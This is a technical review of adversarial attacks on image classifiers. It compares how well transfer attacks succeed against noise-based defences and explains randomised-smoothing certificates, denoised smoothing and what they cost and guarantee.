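| DIM | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% | 28.8% | 19.9% |
| SIA | 94.3% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 69.4% | 88.9% |

The weakest attacks scored about 40% against AT and 26% against RS, and SIA scored only a few points more. Most of these errors are probably on images that the target model would have mislabelled anyway. If repeated FGSM added almost no errors, SIA made RS mislabel only about 8% of the images it would otherwise have labelled correctly, while OPS made it mislabel about 59%. For AT, the corresponding figures are 7% and 35%.

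The targeted results support the view that OPS really transfers to these defences, because ordinary mistakes hardly affect targeted results. With 300 steps, OPS produced the chosen label on 36.3% of images against RS, 39.1% against DiffPure and 45.2% against AT. No other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded 0.4% against RS. OPS did much worse against ordinary networks, with 19.7% on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT. It may produce the kind of change that a smooth network responds to, as the more robust source models did for Springer and colleagues.

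Adding randomness when a model is used therefore doesn't reliably stop transfer attacks. DiffPure adds fresh noise to every image, and OPS still fooled it 88.9% of the time. The large perturbation budget made the attack easier, so this result is little evidence of how robust DiffPure is at 4/255. But DIM had a transfer rate of only 19.9% at the same budget, so an evaluation that stopped at DIM would have made the defence look much stronger.

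Changing the source model can be even more effective than changing the image. One attack in the benchmark, DRA, fine-tunes the source model so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images in each class. DRA scored 85.7% against RS and 70.8% against AT, higher than OPS on both.

The Translation Invariant Method (TIM) blurs the source model's gradient before each step, which makes the perturbation smoother. Against ordinary networks it was much weaker than SIA, with success rates of 57.9% on VGG-16 and 15.3% on ViT. Against RS and DiffPure it was slightly stronger than SIA, at 32.5% and 32.3%. How attacks rank against ordinary networks can therefore be a poor guide to how they rank against defended ones. Because its perturbations are smooth, TIM would be a sensible addition to tests of dithering.

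The Quantization Aware Attack adds simulated rounding to the source model, with the direction of rounding partly random. It targets networks that compute with rounded numbers, which is different from dithering images, but it is an example of an attacker using random rounding. It scored 90.7% on VGG-16, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM, but only 18.1% on ViT. The source model was also specially trained, so the rounding may not account for the whole gain.

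### Low transfer without white-box robustness

Attacks can transfer poorly between two networks that are equally easy to attack directly. Adam and colleagues showed this by training pairs of digit networks to have perpendicular gradients. The average transfer rate fell from 26.8% to 11.7% in one direction and from 31.1% to 13.3% in the other. Direct attacks on each network still succeeded about 95% of the time, so the training had changed the directions in which the networks were vulnerable without making them robust.

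As with DRIFT's filters, an attacker who has both networks can follow the sum of their gradients. If the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, an L2 perturbation needs to be only about 1.4 times as long to have the same first-order effect on both networks as on one. Training for opposite gradients increased transfer to between 43% and 49%, although in theory opposite gradients would be a better defence, since lowering one network's confidence would raise the other's. This may be because the gradients were not exactly opposite and changed direction as the attack moved away from the original image.

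The same caution applies to a network trained on noisy or dithered images. Attacks built on ordinary networks may rarely fool it because its gradients are smaller, or merely because they differ from those of ordinary networks. Only smaller gradients would also help against a white-box attack. Measuring both terms in the formula would help to separate these explanations if the gradients are not masked, but a white-box attack is still the direct test.

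### When transfer is the realistic threat

Many attackers will never have the target's weights. Demontis and colleagues regard an attacker who cannot even query the target as the most realistic case. Someone trying to get a picture past an online filter, for example, may have only one attempt and no access to the scores. Ge and colleagues argue that resisting transfer has some value until researchers find an effective white-box defence, provided that the attacker in the test knows how the defence works.

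Randomness at inference hinders a transfer attacker less than one who relies on queries, because the transfer attacker uses gradients from a source model, which contain none of the target's noise. The noise affects the attack only when the finished image reaches the target, and the attacker can prepare for it by building a perturbation that works on many noisy copies of the image.

Keeping a network's weights secret also protects it less when it resembles a public network. Attacks transferred at high rates between VGG-13 and VGG-19, which have similar designs and were trained on the same data. A public network that a company has slightly adapted may be similarly vulnerable, because an attacker can use the public version to create attacks.

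A convincing transfer test would therefore start with several source models trained with the same noise or dithering as the target. It would average their gradients over noise and image transformations, then check the resulting images on other source models before using them on the target. It would also include smooth perturbations and exclude images that the target already gets wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, since attackers would usually submit them that way. Saving rounds every value to one of 256 levels, so a defence based on rounding or dithering isn't credited with removing changes that saving would have removed anyway.

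## When does noise give a guarantee?

Robust accuracy measured with known attacks is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because an untried attack might lower it. A guarantee also covers untried attacks. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over a model's predictions on noisy copies of an image, can provide such a guarantee.

### From a vote to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f is most likely to give to x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the procedure estimates them:

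1. Train f on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ.
2. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as a guess.
3. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound on the label's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If the bound is above one half, report the label and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius comes from a theorem. Let pA be the probability of the most likely label under noise and pB that of the runner-up. Then g gives x + δ the same label as x for every perturbation δ whose L2 length is less than

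R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB. The procedure sets pB to 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). Ford and colleagues used the same relation for a half-space, but here it gives a minimum distance for the majority vote, whatever the shape of the boundary.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian centred on x + δ. At any point z, the ratio of the new density to the old one is

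exp( (2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²) )

The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier for the defender gives the top label only to points where the ratio is low, so its boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. (Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.) For that classifier, the probability of the top label falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

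and every other classifier with the same pA keeps at least as much. By the same argument, the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The top label stays ahead as long as the first expression exceeds the second, which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < R.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that pA and pB alone can guarantee. For any perturbation δ longer than the radius, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose majority vote under noise changes when δ is added to the image.

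### A worked example

Take a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, and suppose that pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the radius is

R = 0.125 × 4.65 ≈ 0.58

This is slightly more than the standard L2 budget of 0.5. The bound Zhang and Liang used for randomised discretisation would give only σ(pA − pB), or about 0.25, for the same Gaussian noise.

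The L∞ guarantee is much weaker. Dividing the L2 radius by √3,072 gives a guarantee against every change of up to 0.0105 per value, or about 2.7 grey levels. The standard budget of eight levels would need an L2 radius of 1.74.

Estimating pA from samples lowers the radius further. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA is about 0.989 and the radius is 0.57. If 99 of 100 copies agree, the bound is 0.911 and the radius is 0.34. Even when all n copies agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/n), which for 100,000 copies limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 here. Certifying a radius of 1.74 at this noise level would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label.

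### Why the base classifier has to train on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it is of no use if the classifier cannot label noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, compared base classifiers trained with and without noise. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated:

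| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified at 0.25 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with noise | 77% | 59% | 70% | 52% |
| Trained without noise | 10% | 7% | 12% | 4% |

Without noise training, the CIFAR-10 classifier does no better on noisy copies of an image than guessing among the ten classes. Its training data included nothing like these copies, which at σ = 0.25 lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 14 from the original image.

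Smoothing needs a classifier that is accurate on noisy images, and noise training mainly improves that accuracy. Cohen and colleagues showed that minimising cross-entropy on noisy images approximately maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the correct label under noise. In their experiments, training with a different σ from the one used in the vote lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to be worse than too much.

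The choice of σ is a compromise. These are Cohen and colleagues' results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| σ | Clean | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.8σ. Larger noise raises that limit but destroys more of the picture. At σ = 1.0, more than half the clean images get a wrong label or none.

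Cohen and colleagues proved that when an image's width and height double, averaging each two-by-two block of pixels allows twice the noise and doubles the certified L2 radius. The L2 length of a fixed change to every pixel value also doubles, so the L∞ guarantee stays the same.

### Attacking the vote during training

Adversarial training can improve the base classifier, provided that the attack targets the vote. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, looked for the image x′ within an L2 budget of x that maximises

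−log 𝔼[ F(x′ + ξ)ᵧ ]

where Fᵧ is the base classifier's score for the correct label. Ordinary EOT with cross-entropy maximises 𝔼[ −log F(x′ + ξ)ᵧ ] instead, which averages the losses rather than the scores.

Suppose two noisy copies give the correct label scores of 0.98 and 0.02. Lowering the second score to 0.002 raises the average loss by 1.15, although the classifier already mislabels that copy and the vote does not change. It raises the loss of the average score by only 0.02, so an attack on that loss focuses on the copies the classifier still labels correctly. Cohen and colleagues had tried the version that averages the losses and found it ineffective.

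For each training image, the method of Salman and colleagues draws between one and eight noise samples, attacks the average score, and trains the base classifier on the attacked image with the same noise added. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0, and on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at 0.5. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy because it does not prepare the network for noisy copies. The guarantee still comes entirely from the vote, and adversarial training only raises pA.

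### Removing the noise before classification

The base classifier can also be a chain of two networks, one that removes the noise and one that labels the result. Salman and colleagues introduced this in 2020 so that people could get a guarantee for an existing classifier without retraining it. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, not adversarial perturbations, because the guarantee against those comes from the theorem.

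Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to recover pictures from many levels of noise, and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. At step t it expects a picture scaled by √αₜ with noise of variance 1 − αₜ, so the defender picks the step at which

σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ

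with σ measured on the model's own brightness scale. The defender then scales the noisy image by √αₜ, runs the denoiser once and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Running all the remaining steps makes sharper pictures but lowers accuracy, because the model invents details that were not in the original. Training on many noise levels also helps. With noise of σ = 0.5, a vision transformer was 72.3% accurate on images from a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% on images from one trained only at that level.

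The next table compares the methods, using figures that Carlini and colleagues collected from the original papers. Each result uses the noise level that worked best at that radius, and the clean accuracies belong to the classifiers certified at 0.5:

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10 at 0.5 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet at 0.5 | ImageNet at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 75.0% | 43.0% | 67.0% | 49.0% | 19.0% |
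| Adversarially trained smoothing | 75.6% | 57.6% | 65.0% | 56.0% | 27.0% |
| Purpose-built denoiser | 62.0% | 41.0% | 60.0% | 33.0% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser | 91.2% | 65.5% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 29.5% |

The CIFAR-10 figures in the last row come from a classifier that was also fine-tuned on denoised images. Part of the gain comes from better classifiers and more data, since the CIFAR-10 transformer was first trained on a much larger collection of photographs. A fine-tuned network trained only on CIFAR-10 still reached 63.8% at 0.5, so the denoiser accounts for most of the improvement.

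The diffusion denoiser loses its advantage at large radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1% of images, compared with 20.0% for adversarially trained smoothing. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the denoiser turns very noisy images into convincing pictures of the wrong object.

### The current standing

Several later methods address that weakness. Jang (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, uses the classifier's confidence to identify denoised images that no longer show the original object and leaves them out of fine-tuning. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, do nearly the opposite, searching for noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify and then training the classifier on the result. They report record certified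 accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) replaced the denoiser and classifier with one network that labels noisy images directly. The network learns to represent a clean image and its noisy versions in similar ways. On ImageNet, it beat the diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues by an average of 5.3 points across radii, and by up to 11.6 points at larger radii. It also cut computation by a factor of 85 on average.

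Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tried to avoid the compromise over σ by choosing it separately for each image. They proved that the theorem still holds if σ stays constant throughout the certified region. One smoothed network picks σ and certifies its choice, a second one labels the image, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. These are their ImageNet results with 10,000 noisy copies per image:

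| Noise level | Clean | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per image, earlier method | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Chosen per image, new method | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The advertised 17.1% gain at a radius of 1.0 is relative to the earlier method and amounts to seven percentage points. A fixed σ of 0.5 did better than the new method at every radius up to 1.5, even without the fine-tuning the new method received. The benefit of the new method is that a single system also certifies some images at a radius of 2.0.

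*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, with certification nearly ten times faster. These are L1 radii, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. An L1 radius of 3.0 covers a uniform change of only a quarter of a grey level per value, so the figures are not comparable with the L2 results. The method replaces sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear around the image. Its accuracy falls much less as the radius grows than that of the best earlier method in the same comparison, which drops from 69.8% to 29.2%. It would be worth checking how much of this difference comes from the linear approximation.

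A network can also have a guarantee without noise. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output can change by at most K times the length of the perturbation. If a two-class network picks its label from the sign of its output f(x), the label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K from x. This certificate needs no sampling and has no chance of error. Earlier networks of this kind were small and did poorly on ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters and improved on previous certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8%.

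### What the guarantee costs

Smoothing lowers clean accuracy even with a good denoiser. Carlini and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier that was 88.6% accurate on its own. Its accuracy fell to 82.8% with the noise level that worked best at a radius of 0.5, and to 60.0% with the level that worked best at 2.0.

Certification is also slow because the classifier must run on many noisy copies of each image. With 100,000 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet one, or about 15 hours for their 500 ImageNet test images. Carlini and colleagues' denoiser and classifier processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies a second on a much faster processor, a rate at which 100,000 copies take about two minutes. Lei and colleagues timed an earlier diffusion method at 52 minutes for one ImageNet photograph with only 10,000 copies. Choosing σ for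 each image raised Sun and colleagues' time on CIFAR-10 from 14.07 to 22.58 seconds.

A classifier in use needs fewer noisy copies, because it has to find only the label, not the radius. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds to vote over 100 copies. It was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%, where the votes for the two leading labels were too close. With 10,000 copies it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%.

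### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to every perturbation shorter than R, however the attacker found it. It holds even if an adaptive attacker knows the weights, the noise level and the whole procedure, and has unlimited computing power. Gradient masking is irrelevant because the proof does not use gradients. However, the attacker must not know the sampled noise in advance, so smoothing with a fixed seed loses the guarantee.

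The theorem gives no guarantee for perturbations larger than R. The label may change just outside the radius, as it does for a linear classifier, or it may never change. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples for some images at 1.5 times the certified radius. Rotations and other transformations that change many pixel values by large amounts usually fall far outside the certified radius.

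The certified radii are also small by the standards of L∞ attacks. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of a third of a grey level to every value, and covering the usual budget of 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 24% of images in 2019 at a radius of 1.75, which is just enough to cover 8/255. The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. Some of the gap exists because certificates understate robustness, and some may exist because AutoAttack misses adversarial examples.

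*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. One reason for caution is that a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable within a given radius, so the label can still be wrong. Researchers can check labels on a test set, but a classifier in use has no correct label to compare against. An attacker who changes an image by more than the radius may produce one that is misclassified and still certified.

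The guarantee also applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, which a real system can only estimate from samples. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation inside the guaranteed radius. In the worked example, one of length 0.5 could lower the top label's share from 99% to 63%. The ideal vote would still give the right label. But in a vote over 100 noisy copies, at least 67 must agree to pass Cohen and colleagues' test at the 0.1% level, so the system would abstain about three times in four. Each vote also has up to a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong label, and an attacker can make repeated attempts.

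A defence that adds Gaussian noise and classifies the image once does not get this guarantee, even if it uses the same network and σ as a certified classifier. Under the same perturbation of length 0.5, one noisy copy could get the wrong label 37% of the time. A network that trains on noise and then runs without it does not get the guarantee either, because the theorem applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the network's answer on the clean image.
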